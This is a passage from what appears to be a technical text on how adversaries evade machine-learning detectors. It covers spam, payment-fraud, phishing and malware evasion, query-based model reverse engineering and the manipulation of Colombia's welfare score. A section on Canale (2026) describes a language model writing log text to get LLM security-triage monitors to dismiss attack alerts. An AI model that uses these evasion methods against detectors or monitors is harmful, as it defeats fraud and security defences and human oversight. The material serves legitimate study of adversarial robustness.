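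The best set is the minimum-cost disguise, which Dalvi and colleagues call the minimum cost camouflage. Let zᵢᵥ be 1 if the adversary changes feature i to value v and 0 otherwise, and let cᵢᵥ be the cost of that change and dᵢᵥ the fall in the score. The adversary's problem is to

minimise Σ cᵢᵥ zᵢᵥ subject to Σ dᵢᵥ zᵢᵥ ≥ gap

with at most one new value for each feature. This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which a hiker with a weight limit has to choose which items to pack and cannot take part of an item. The problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect any method to solve every large case quickly. Checking every combination soon becomes hopeless, since fifty possible edits can be combined in more than 10¹⁵ ways.

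Dynamic programming gets round this by solving smaller versions of the problem and reusing the answers. Let C(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by at least w using only the first i edits in the table. The spammer either makes edit i or doesn't, so

C(i, w) = the smaller of C(i − 1, w) and C(i − 1, w − dᵢ) + cᵢ

The cost is zero once w is zero or less, and infinite if the score still has to fall and no edits are left. These are some of the values for the example:

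| Edits available | Fall of 0.7 | Fall of 1.6 | Fall of 2.1 | Fall of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | £3 | £3 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Price, "free" | £2 | £2 | £5 | £5 |
| Price, "free", capitals | £2 | £2 | £4 | £4 |
| All four | £1 | £2 | £3 | £4 |

When the greeting isn't available, a fall of 3.0 costs at least £4. If the spammer leaves the capitals alone, the fall costs £5, from the row above. If the spammer removes them for £2, the other edits have to supply the remaining 1.6, which costs another £2, also from the row above. Making the greeting available doesn't lower the cost, because using it would cost £1 plus £4 for the remaining 2.1.

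The method requires each score to be a whole number of steps. With steps of 0.1, the gap is 30 steps, so a full table for fifty edits would have 1,500 entries. If the spammer rounded to whole points, removing the price and adding a greeting would appear to lower the score by 3, the full gap, and the spammer might send a message that the filter stops. Finer steps make such mistakes rarer but require a longer table.

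The disguise is only worth using if it costs less than the adversary gains by getting through. If a thousand delivered messages bring in £4.50, the £4 disguise is worth making, but a spammer who chose edits by their ratios would find only the £5 one and wrongly give up. Dalvi and colleagues also give a quick way to identify messages that aren't worth disguising. The best edit lowers the score by 0.9 per pound, so £4.50 of edits can lower it by at most 4.05, and the spammer can leave any message with a larger gap unchanged.

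Choosing by ratio may rarely do so badly in practice. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) tested a search that repeatedly makes the change with the best ratio of score to cost. On a set of about 600,000 financial transactions, its success rate was within a percentage point of those of searches that kept the best 10 or 100 options at every step. But their attacker could change only three features of a transaction (the type of card, the email domain and the device), which left few combinations that a search keeping only one option could miss.

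Kireev and colleagues also let the gain differ between records, since a fraudster can afford to spend more on disguising a $2,000 payment than a $200 one. Their adversary disguises a record only if the gain exceeds the cost by a chosen margin. For a payment of fixed value, the adversary can therefore spend at most the gain minus the margin.

### Features that can change by any amount

The problem is much easier if features can take any value and the cost grows in proportion to the change. Suppose the score is Σ wᵢxᵢ and moving feature i by one unit costs aᵢ. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, point out that the adversary then needs to change only one feature, the one with the largest |wᵢ|/aᵢ. Money spent on any other feature would have lowered the score further if the adversary had spent it on this one. The cheapest disguise costs

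gap × aᵢ / |wᵢ|

for that feature. If the spammer could go on lengthening the greeting at the same rate, closing the gap of 3.0 would cost 3.0/0.9, or £3.33, and no other edit would be needed.

Most features can be changed only up to a limit. If the spammer could make any fraction of each edit, up to the whole, working down the ranking by ratio would find the cheapest disguise. The spammer would add the full greeting, replace "free" completely and pay £0.71 to change about a third of the capitals, for a total of £3.71. The actual cost is £4, which is £0.29 more, because each edit must be made in full or not at all.

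### Disguising the Ling-Spam messages

Dalvi and colleagues tested their method on Ling-Spam, a public collection of 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the same list. They fitted a naive Bayes filter without allowing for adversaries, then computed the best response of a spammer who knew the filter completely.

Getting a message through was worth 20 to this spammer. In one version, the spammer could add words at a cost of 1 each, for a limit of 20 words. In another, each added character cost 0.1, for a limit of 200 characters. In the last, the spammer could not add anything but could replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, at a cost of 1 per word. The table gives the number of spam messages, out of 481, that the filter missed.

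| Penalty for stopping a good message | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam left untouched | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Words added | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Words added, priced by length | 477 | 477 | 477 |
| Synonyms swapped | 408 | 413 | 414 |

With the lowest penalty, the filter caught about four in five spam messages before the spammer added words to them, and none afterward. It blocked only one or two good messages in each case, so anyone judging it by complaints about lost mail would not have noticed the failure.

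When every added word carries the same penalty, the spammer can add the words that lower the score most until the message passes. Finding these words took less than 5 milliseconds per email. When the penalty depended on word length, choosing the words became a knapsack problem again, and the time rose to around 500 milliseconds. Synonyms worked less well, probably because a spammer limited to them can't add words like "syntax" that are typical of good mail. The synonym test also used a filter that counted repeated words, so the 94 misses on untouched spam may not be an exact baseline for it.

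Ling-Spam probably makes adding words look more effective than it would be against most people's filters. All its good mail came from one academic field, whose technical terms are rare in advertisements and therefore worth many points. The results also describe a spammer who knows every word's weight and a filter whose makers did not expect spammers to adapt.

### Models that do more than add

In naive Bayes, a word is worth the same number of points whatever else is in the message. Many other models have curved scores, so the best feature to change depends on the features' current values. Suppose a score is x₁² + x₂² and a record starts at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2. At first, reducing x₁ lowers the score at a rate of 6 per unit, while reducing x₂ lowers it at a rate of 4. Once x₁ is below 2, reducing x₂ lowers the score faster.

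These rates of change make up the score's gradient. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used it to search for disguises. Their adversary starts from the original record x⁰, calculates the gradient and moves a short distance in the direction that lowers the score g fastest. It then recalculates the gradient at the new point and moves again. If a step takes the record further from x⁰ than a set limit, the adversary pulls it back to the limit. The search ends when another step would hardly lower the score. In symbols, the adversary tries to

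minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures how much the record has changed. This differs from the minimum-cost disguise, which stops as soon as the record passes. A defender could catch records that only just pass by moving the threshold slightly, so Biggio and colleagues have the adversary use the whole allowance to push the score as low as possible.

The search can fail by reaching a place where every small step makes the score worse, or no better, while the detector still flags the record. It may also reach a region with very few past records, where fitting hardly constrains the score and an adversary working from an imperfect copy of the detector can't trust a low one. Biggio and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards similarity to known legitimate records:

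minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum covers n legitimate records xᵢ. The function k is large when x is close to xᵢ and shrinks with distance at a rate controlled by h, so the term pulls the search towards places where legitimate records are common. The weight λ sets the strength of this pull. The term is called mimicry. Its drawback is that the search no longer takes the most direct route to a low score, so the record may need more changes to pass.

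Biggio and colleagues illustrated the difference by altering an image of a handwritten 3 until a linear model classified it as a 7. Without mimicry, the altered image barely resembled a 7. Adding mimicry made the score fall more slowly, and the final image looked like a blend of the two digits.

They then tested detectors of malicious PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. The features were counts of keywords in the file's internal structure, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. With the threshold set to wrongly stop 0.5% of harmless files, a linear model missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. A linear model's gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack followed the ranking method for features with limits, adding the keyword with the largest weight until its count reached the allowed maximum of 100 and then moving on to the next.

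The neural networks in this test at first seemed much harder to evade, largely because the first search was weak. Their gradient contains the factor g(1 − g), where g is the score on a scale from 0 to 1. If a network gives a file a score of 0.999, the factor is about 0.001, so small changes barely move the score. The first search therefore stopped almost at once for most files. Adding the mimicry term gave the search a direction to follow even where the score was flat, and it evaded the networks far more often. Against the linear model, which had no flat regions, mimicry made the attack less successful within the same number of changes.

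Gradients don't help with decision trees, because their scores change in jumps. An adversary can instead search through possible records in order of cost, starting with the original, then the cheapest single change, and so on until one gets past the model. This finds the exact minimum-cost disguise for any model, as long as the number of possible records is manageable. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) applies this search to phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. Its data describe 11,055 sites by 30 features, each with at most three values. It assigns a cost of 1 to a change that a phisher could make within a day, and 4 to one that takes weeks, such as building up a history of visitors.

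In a comparison of a linear model with three kinds of model built from decision trees, accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%, but the median cost of disguising a site that the model had caught was 2 for all four. For each model, three features accounted for between 82% and 96% of the changes in these disguises. Most of these features had a low cost to change, such as the state of the site's security certificate. A more complicated model can't raise the median cost if most of the sites it catches can still pass after one or two low-cost changes.

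These findings are limited because the dataset dates from 2015 and lacks many signals that current detectors use, and because Allagan and colleagues assigned the costs themselves. Features with low assigned costs will naturally appear in the cheapest disguises. But even with surface features made four times as expensive, about as costly as the slow-changing ones, the same three features accounted for 82% of the changes for one of the tree models, so that model must also have been relying heavily on them.

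### Colombia's poverty score

Researchers ran all of these attacks on their own copies of detectors. In Colombia, large numbers of people appear to have benefited from altered records after officials learned a formula that was in actual use. Between 1994 and 2003, municipalities interviewed households about their housing, utilities, schooling, family and income. A computer program supplied by the central government combined the answers into a score from 0, for the poorest, to 100. Families in towns and cities could get subsidised health insurance if they scored 47 or less, so a family at 52 had a gap of 5.

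In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied the records of about 18 million urban residents, roughly 40% of Colombia's population. Sometime after July 1997, the government gave municipal officials the scoring formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. Until then, the number of people at each score had changed smoothly around the cutoff of 47. From 1998, it dropped sharply just above the cutoff. The estimated size of the drop was 0.024 in 1997, too small to distinguish from chance, then 0.868 in 1998 and 1.683 in 2001.

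Somebody could have produced this pattern by replacing true scores with lower ones. To check, Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. The housing and utilities parts matched for more than 99% of households, education for 97.5%, and family and income for 88.6%. Most of the mismatches in family and income came from the figure for the minimum wage, which municipalities may have entered wrongly by accident. The distribution of recalculated scores also dropped sharply at 47. In most places, then, the false information was in the answers themselves. A few municipalities instead recorded scores that no set of answers could produce.

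Camacho and Conover also looked for families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical. They found about 415,000 people in suspicious clusters, and 97% of them scored below 47, compared with half of the people in a 1993 national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with around 45,000 people on a single day, all of whom scored 31. These people lived in different neighbourhoods but had the same schooling, earnings and possessions.

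A score of 31 is much lower than necessary, so this disguise changed the record more than it had to. But an official probably cared mainly about effort and the risk of getting caught. Copying one set of answers known to qualify took less effort than working out the smallest change for each family, though it left more obvious traces.

The evidence went against two other explanations for the break at 47. The formula itself might have produced more scores just below 47, but when Camacho and Conover counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers, they found no break there. A recession in 1999 might have made more people poor, but they also found no break when they applied the formula to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody could gain by lying.

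Municipalities also chose when to hold interviews, but there is little sign that they reached poorer people later. The municipalities interviewing in later years were not significantly poorer, and the balance between poorer and richer neighbourhoods within them stayed roughly constant. In one large municipality with a sharp break, the blocks interviewed after 1998 were no worse off than those interviewed before. Any of these changes would also have lowered scores generally, which would not explain a sudden drop exactly at the cutoff just after officials received the formula.

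The evidence points to local officials, or people working for them, altering answers during or after data entry. The 45,000 people with identical scores had the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry worker, which is hard to explain if households lied independently. Politicians also had a motive, because a family that gained health insurance might vote for the mayor's party. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more closely contested, but only in the six months before an election. That comparison uses 132 observations, so it is weaker evidence than the copied answers. The published version, Camacho and Conover (2011), calls the behaviour corrupt.

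Some households probably lied as well. Camacho and Conover mention stories of families hiding possessions and borrowing children for the interview. They roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed over the whole period, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified.

In the country of Georgia, households did the altering themselves. *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2024) studied a welfare score with an important cutoff at 65,000. The distribution of scores from the first assessment was smooth around the cutoff, but after reassessments too many households were just below it. The share of households asking for a new assessment jumped from about 10% to 30% at the cutoff, while reassessments started by the welfare agency showed no jump. Households that requested reassessment often no longer reported livestock, which they may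 have sold or hidden before the inspector arrived. They did not report less land or worse housing, which are harder to move or misreport.

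## How an adversary learns a model it cannot see

Colombian officials had the scoring formula in a pamphlet, but most spammers and fraudsters see only what happens to the records they send, such as whether a message reaches a test account or a payment goes through. They don't need to reconstruct the whole detector from these results. Although a bank has to classify millions of different payments well, a thief needs only one that passes and is easy to disguise, and doesn't have to know how the detector treats the rest.

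### What the adversary has to find

Lowd and Meek turned this into an exact problem. The adversary starts with one record that the detector flags and one that it passes. It can then submit any record it likes as a query and see the verdict. It also knows its own costs. If xᵃ is the record it would send if there were no detector, such as the advertisement that sells best, then sending x instead costs

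a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where aᵢ is the cost of moving feature i by one unit. The adversary succeeds if it finds a passing record that costs at most k times as much as the minimum-cost disguise. The number of queries must also stay manageable, which here means that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and of the length of the numbers that describe the detector and the two starting records. Lowd and Meek call this adversarial classifier reverse engineering, though the adversary may end up knowing little about the detector.

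How hard it is to find the best passing record depends on which records the adversary prefers as well as on the detector. An adversary who valued all passing records equally would need no queries, because it already has one. But suppose a detector with 30 yes/no features passes only two of the roughly one billion possible records. An adversary who knows one of the two and would much prefer the other can only guess. No bank could use such a detector, because it would stop nearly every customer. Finding the preferred record is much easier when the detector adds up points.

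### Crossing the boundary

In the toy example, the bank stops a £1,400 payment made at noon from an unfamiliar phone to a payee added that day. It passes a £300 payment from the customer's usual phone to an old payee. A thief can turn the stopped payment into the passing one by changing one feature at a time and submitting the result. Changing the phone lowers the score from 5.5 to 3.5, so the payment passes. The thief now has two payments that differ only in the phone but get different verdicts, and can conclude that an unfamiliar phone counts against a payment. The search needs at most one query per feature, because after the last change the payment is identical to the one that passed.

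If features can take any value, the adversary can also measure their weights. Only the ratios between weights matter, since doubling every weight and the threshold leaves all verdicts unchanged, so the adversary can give the feature it has just found a weight of 1. It repeatedly halves the interval between a flagged value of this feature and a passing one until it has a record that only just passes. Ten halvings shrink the interval about a thousandfold. It then moves the feature one unit further in the safe direction, so the record passes by a margin of 1. For each of the other features in turn, it finds how far that feature must move to use up the margin. A feature that has to move by d has a weight of 1/d.

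Suppose the detector's hidden weights are 2, 0.5 and 4, and the adversary starts with the first feature, counting its weight as 1. The second feature has to move by 4 units before the verdict changes, so its weight on the adversary's scale is ¼. The third has to move by half a unit, so its weight is 2. If the three features cost £1, £0.10 and £5 per unit to change, they lower the score on this scale by 1, 2.5 and 0.4 per pound. As with a known linear model, the adversary should spend all its money on the second feature, which lowers the score most per pound. It can find how far to move that feature with one more search, starting from the ideal record.

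Lowd and Meek proved that this method gets as close to the minimum cost as the adversary wants. Greater precision takes few extra queries, because each halving of the search range doubles the precision. They assumed that the adversary can change any feature by as much as necessary.

### Yes/no features

Yes/no features, such as whether a message contains a word, have no midpoint for an adversary to test. Lowd and Meek proved that it can be very hard even to find out which of these features affect the model's output.

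Suppose a detector flags a record when its points exceed 12. Three features are worth 3, 5 and 9 points, and a fourth is worth 0.5. The fourth can change the result only when the others add up to exactly 12, as 3 and 9 do. If the threshold were 11, the fourth feature would never matter, because no combination of the others adds up to 11. To tell whether a small feature matters, the adversary may therefore have to work out whether some of a long list of numbers add up to a given total. This is the subset-sum problem, which is related to the knapsack problem and is also NP-hard. Even an adversary who knew all the weights would have to solve it.

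But the adversary can find a good disguise without the answer. Suppose all changes are equally undesirable, as they are for a spammer who wants to alter as few words as possible. The spammer starts from the legitimate message that passed and lists the changes that would turn the ideal advertisement into it. The spammer then drops any change the message can pass without, and replaces two changes with a single new one whenever the message still passes. When neither step can shorten the list further, it is at most twice as long as the shortest possible one.

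To see why, suppose the shortest list has m changes and the spammer's has more than 2m. We can ignore any changes the lists share. The best change on the short list must lower the score by at least 1/m of the required amount. The spammer's list has at least m pairs of changes plus one extra. The message must fail without the extra change, since otherwise the spammer would have dropped it, so the m pairs together lower the score by less than the required amount. The weakest pair must therefore lower it by less than 1/m of that amount. Replacing that pair with the best change from the short list would keep the message passing, so the search can't have finished.

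The search can still stop before it finds the smallest set of changes. Suppose the score must fall by 3.0 and the spammer has found three changes that lower it by 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8. Two other changes would be enough, because each lowers the score by 1.5. But replacing any two of the original three with one of these lowers the score by at most 2.6 in total, so the spammer stops at three changes, 1.5 times the minimum. The guarantee also applies only when all changes are equally undesirable to the spammer.

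### The Hotmail experiment

Lowd and Meek fitted two filters to 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. Both filters used almost 290,000 yes/no features. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other was a maximum entropy model, which also adds up points but fits them all together instead of one word at a time. In testing, both stopped 10% of legitimate mail, although inconsistent labels probably inflated that figure.

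The simulated spammer did not know the full list of features and worked with words that anyone might guess. Its word list was 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common words in the mail, or 1,000 words picked at random. Lowd and Meek ran the search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list, starting each run from one spam message and one legitimate message.

| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries in one run |
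|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Dictionary | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 commonest | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Dictionary | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 commonest | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The median disguise changed 11% to 17% more words than necessary, and the worst changed 50% more, well within the guarantee. Using the short lists cut the number of queries by about nine-tenths, but the spammer then had to change 8 to 11 more words to pass the naive Bayes filter and 2 more to pass the maximum entropy filter. The maximum entropy filter was easier to search because more of its weights were large, so a disguise needed fewer words and the spammer had fewer changes to test.

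The table leaves out 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs. In those runs, swapping words in the body of the message never changed the verdict, so the spammer could not find a boundary to work from. Lowd and Meek thought that a real spammer could probably solve this by also changing the subject line or by starting from a different pair of messages.

A spammer who sent one test message a second would need three days for the median dictionary search against naive Bayes, and 75 days for the longest. In a poster on the same work, Lowd and Meek call the number of queries reasonable and suggest sending them in parallel. They designed the method to be easy to analyse, and expected that someone who knew the field could succeed with far fewer queries.

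### Detectors with curved boundaries

For continuous features, Lowd and Meek's adversary measures every weight before choosing a disguise. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that an adversary can find a disguise without measuring the weights, and that this search also works for many detectors with curved boundaries. It requires only that either the flagged records or the passing ones form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two members stays in the set. Both sets are convex for a detector that adds up points, while only the passing set is convex for an anomaly detector that passes everything within a fixed distance of a typical record. Mapping a convex boundary in full can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features.

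The search is simplest when the flagged set is convex. Suppose a spammer knows that the cheapest disguise costs between £1 and £16, and wants to know whether £4 is enough. The spammer submits messages that each spend the whole £4 on one feature, moving it either up or down. If one of them passes, £4 is enough. If the detector flags them all, it must also flag every other message that costs £4 or less, including those that change several features, because each is a weighted average of those already flagged. Five such rounds bring the upper and lower limits within 10% of each other. With 50 features, each round takes at most 100 queries, so the search takes at most 500. Nelson and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee a result in fewer queries than there are features.

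When only the passing set is convex, the smallest disguise that works may require changing several features at once, so testing one feature at a time can miss it. The adversary instead takes a random walk among passing records to find the middle of the region, discards the part where disguises require larger changes, and repeats. The number of queries grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of features. For 50 features that is over 300 million, before constant factors, so the method is efficient only in theory.

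The way costs combine also matters. Everything so far has assumed that the costs of separate changes add up. If the adversary instead cares about straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, then testing one feature at a time no longer rules out the combinations. For a convex flagged set, Nelson and colleagues proved that getting within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum can take at least

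[ (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1) ]^((D − 2)/2)

queries, where D is the number of features. With 50 features, coming within 10% of the minimum can require more than 10¹⁸ queries. For an adversary who is content to pay up to twice the minimum, the same formula gives only about 1,000. It is a lower limit, so it doesn't prove that 1,000 would be enough, but it does show that the alarming number depends on wanting a nearly perfect disguise.

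### Practising on a copy

An adversary can learn much faster from a detector that reveals its score. Many models report a probability p that a record is bad, where

log [p / (1 − p)] = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

Each query then gives one equation in the unknown weights, and n + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all n weights and b. Copying a filter with 290,000 features exactly would take about 290,000 queries, roughly as many as Lowd and Meek's spammer needed to disguise one message in the median dictionary search. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) demonstrated attacks of this kind on the online prediction services of Amazon and BigML. The queries don't have to be realistic records, as the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) points out, but the attacker must know what type of model it is copying. Hiding the scores makes copying harder but doesn't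 prevent it, because an attacker can still fit a surrogate model to the verdicts.

An adversary may be able to fit a surrogate without querying the model. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) studied an attacker who knows the detector's features and collects similar data. A disguise that works on the surrogate transfers if it also gets past the real detector.

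Whether it does depends largely on two directions: the one in which the surrogate's score falls fastest, and the one in which the detector's does. If the attacker moves a record a short distance d in the surrogate's direction, the detector's score falls by about

d × (steepness of the detector's score) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. Suppose the detector's weights on two features are 2 and 1, and the surrogate gets them the wrong way round. The cosine is then 0.8, so the attacker still gets 80% of the fall that full knowledge would have given. As in the image experiments, models fitted to similar data tend to rely on similar features, which keeps the angle small.

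Demontis and colleagues confirmed these effects on handwritten digits, photographs of faces and Android malware, with models ranging from linear ones to neural networks. Detectors with steeper scores were easier to fool. Simple surrogates usually worked better than complicated ones. A complicated surrogate's scores have many small dips caused by chance patterns in the sample, and an attacker's search can settle in a dip that the real detector doesn't have.

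An attacker working from a surrogate should also change a record more than it would need to if it could see the detector. The smallest change that gets a record past the surrogate only just succeeds, so even a small difference between the two models could leave the record flagged. Demontis and colleagues therefore had the attacker make the largest change allowed, as Biggio and colleagues did.

The method relies on similar data. Anyone with an email account can collect spam and ordinary mail, but a thief will have more trouble getting a large sample of a bank's honest payments. An attacker who can't query the model also has to use a disguise to find out whether it works.

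### The price of being flagged

Counting queries treats them all as equally expensive. But a bank that stops several strange payments from one account may freeze the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, proposed measuring the cost of a search as

(all queries × c₀) + (flagged queries × c_flagged)

where c₀ is the small cost of sending anything and c_flagged is the much larger cost of getting caught. They examined five published attacks on image classifiers and found that the classifier flagged at least half of the queries in every one.

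An attacker can have fewer queries flagged by making more queries in total. Suppose the line from a passing record to the attacker's ideal one is divided into 10,000 steps, with the detector's boundary somewhere along it. Repeated halving finds the boundary in about 14 queries, of which around seven are flagged. Testing one step at a time from the passing end raises only one flag but could take 10,000 queries. Testing every 100th step until the first flag, and then every step from the last point that passed, raises two flags and takes at most about 200 queries.

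With searches of this kind, Debenedetti and colleagues cut the flagged queries of one attack by a little more than half, but needed two to three times as many harmless ones. The searches also worked against a commercial detector of sexual images, reducing the median attack's flagged queries from 172 to 79. For attacks that measured change by straight-line distance, the most cautious version reduced flagged queries by less than half but needed at least 350 times as many harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if one flagged query is as bad for the attacker as around 1,000 harmless ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) later offered a method that adapts to any such ratio.

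Even with these reductions, an attack may need too many queries to go unnoticed. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender, who can then limit the sender's traffic, block it or have a person look into it. In Lowd and Meek's setting with the fewest queries, the median was 9,000. Even if the filter blocked only one in fifty, it would block 180 messages. Spreading the queries over many accounts would hide them better, but the spammer would have to obtain the accounts.

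A search by halving discards half of the remaining range after each verdict, so one wrong verdict can permanently send it to the wrong place. If 10% of verdicts are wrong at random, submitting each record three times and taking the majority verdict brings the error rate below 3%, but triples the number of queries. Repetition does not help if the same mistake recurs every time. Slow verdicts are also a problem, because each halving depends on the previous verdict. If a bank took a day over each payment, 14 halvings would take two weeks, and the bank might refit its detector in the meantime. Lowd and Meek left open how well their method copes with noise and whether what a spammer learns about a filter today is still useful tomorrow. The guarantees of Nelson and colleagues also assume a detector that never changes and always gives the same verdict on the same record, which is one reason some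 defenders add randomness on purpose.

### An attacker with eight attempts

An attacker that can guess well needs far fewer queries. Canale (2026) tested this in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* on language models that triage security alerts. In a simulated technology company with 200 employees, ordinary activity and 26 types of attack left traces in the logs. Other software combined suspicious events into alerts. A language model then either closed each alert as harmless or left it for human analysts, so a closed alert corresponds to a record that passes.

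An intruder can choose the text in some of the logged fields, such as the name of a program. Canale had a second language model write this text. The second model received only the verdict and could then try again, up to eight times against Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small Google model, and up to four times against the stronger Gemini 4. In the table, the fixed rule lets the model under attack close an alert only if its stated confidence is at least 90% and the other software has not rated the risk as very high.

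| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the test | 46 | 28 |
| Closed with no added text | 19 | 4 |
| Left for the attacker to try | 27 | 24 |
| Of these, closed after 1 attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Closed within 4 attempts | 37% | 17% |
| Closed within 8 attempts | 56% | – |
| Closed within 4 attempts, with the fixed rule | 22% | 8% |
| Closed within 8 attempts, with the fixed rule | 30% | – |

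The attacker did not estimate the target model's weights or locate its decision boundary. It presumably did so well with so few queries because a language model can already predict fairly well what harmless activity looks like, as can a surrogate fitted to similar data. In a separate test, fixed phrases instructing the target model what to conclude almost never worked.

The rise from 22% to 56% doesn't prove that the attacker was learning from the verdicts. Each attempt after the first succeeded about 8% of the time, and Canale reports elsewhere a background rate of around 10% of verdicts flipping in a paired comparison. Rewording the attack without using the verdicts might therefore have worked nearly as well. The counts are also small, since the 56% represents 15 successful attacks and Gemini 4's 17% represents four.

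Text written against one model had some effect on another. Canale replayed the attacker's 227 texts against a small model, trained for triage, that the attacker had never queried. The share of prompts that led one version of this model to close an attack rose from 28% to between 36% and 40%. In a second version, which had further training, the share changed little, from 15% to between 13% and 21%. But an attacker who could pick the best text for each case would have got the second version to close 11 of 34 attacks, compared with 5 without added text. Picking the best text takes feedback, so the attacker would again need to make queries.

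Probing was also easy to notice, because more than 80% of the attempts led the model to call the activity malicious. Canale suggests treating such a run of failures as itself evidence of an attack. The attacker did even worse against a complete system, in which a fixed policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and one attack usually raised several alerts. With four rounds of feedback, the attacker twice got Gemini 4 to close the alert it was working on, but each time another alert from the same attack remained. None of the seven attacks it tried to hide disappeared from the analysts' queue, though all seven attempts would fail about 6% of the time even if one in three normally succeeded.

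## Why a disguised record must still do its job

Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer could swap words until a message passed, even if the result no longer made sense. A real spammer needs people to read the message and respond to it. Similarly, a thief has to send an actual payment, and a malicious program has to run.

### Changing the numbers and changing the payment

In the toy example, the thief's £1,400 payment scores 5.5, and it would pass with a score of 4 or less. Changing any one of three features would lower the score enough to pass.

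| Feature changed | New score | What the thief has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The device becomes familiar | 3.5 | Get hold of the customer's own phone |
| The payee is no longer new that day | 4 | Wait until tomorrow and hope the customer notices nothing |
| The amount is no longer over £1,000 | 3.5 | Give up £400 |

A search that counts changed features ranks these disguises equally, since each changes one yes/no answer. But they differ greatly in how hard they are for the thief to carry out, and the first may be impossible.

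The thief might try to keep the whole £1,400 by sending £700 twice. But suppose the bank also adds 2 points when the account has already paid the same new payee that day. The first £700 scores 3.5 and passes, while the second scores 5.5 and doesn't. Splitting the payment changed a feature the thief wanted to leave alone, and the thief got only £700, less than a single payment of £1,000 would have brought in.

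Some combinations of numbers can't occur. If the bank also counted payments to the payee in earlier months, a search might easily raise that count to 12 while still marking the payee as new that day, a combination no real payment has.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe what a disguise needs besides numbers that get past the detector. They call the set of real objects, such as payments or programs, the problem space, and the lists of numbers that describe them the feature space. A detector only has to turn an object into numbers, but an adversary who has calculated numbers that evade it has to turn them back into an object. For programs, there is no general way to do this, since many programs share the same features and some combinations of features belong to no working program.

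A usable disguise has to meet four conditions. First, the adversary must be able to make the change. Often they can add things to an object but not remove them. Second, the altered object must still do its job. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this condition by a set of tests that both versions must pass. Third, the object must look plausible to a person who inspects it. Fourth, the disguise must survive any cleaning the defender does before running the detector. Early spam filters, for example, stripped out stray punctuation.

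Meeting these conditions usually has side effects on other features. If z is the original object, T the alteration and φ the step that turns an object into numbers, the detector receives

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where x is the original list of numbers, δ the change the adversary wanted and η the side effects. In the split payment, δ lowers the amount and η marks the second payment as a repeat. Side effects can raise or lower the score, and for programs the adversary generally can't calculate them exactly in advance. Aiming for a lower score than necessary leaves some room for them.

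Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real disguise exists only if some permitted change to the numbers gets past the detector. A defender who has ruled out every such change is therefore safe, provided the permitted changes include everything that real alterations can produce. A successful change to the numbers guarantees a real disguise only if the adversary can carry out any permitted change exactly. Someone editing an image can, because they can set each pixel separately, but the thief in the table can't.

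### Edits that affect one another

Side effects also undermine Dalvi and colleagues' method for finding the minimum-cost disguise, because its table of lowest costs relies on each edit lowering the score by a fixed amount, whatever else the adversary changes.

Suppose an attacker can add two pieces of harmless code to a malicious app. One lowers the score by 2.0 and the other by 1.6, but both need the same phone permission, which raises the score by 0.8. Added alone, the pieces lower the score by 1.2 and 0.8, so adding their table entries gives 2.0 for the pair. But the app needs the permission only once, so the true fall is 2.8. If the gap is 2.5, relying on the table would wrongly rule out a disguise that works. The table overstates the fall when both pieces add the same score-lowering feature, because the detector counts that feature only once.

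Pierazzi and colleagues used an approximate search to evade DREBIN, a detector of malicious Android apps. DREBIN adds up points for yes/no features of an app, such as permissions and web addresses. Their data covered about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, and their attacker knew the detector completely. The attacker collected working pieces of code from harmless apps and estimated the side effects of each by placing it in an almost empty app. The search then added pieces to a malicious app, starting with those that lowered its score most, until the app passed. The added code never ran, so the malicious part behaved as before.

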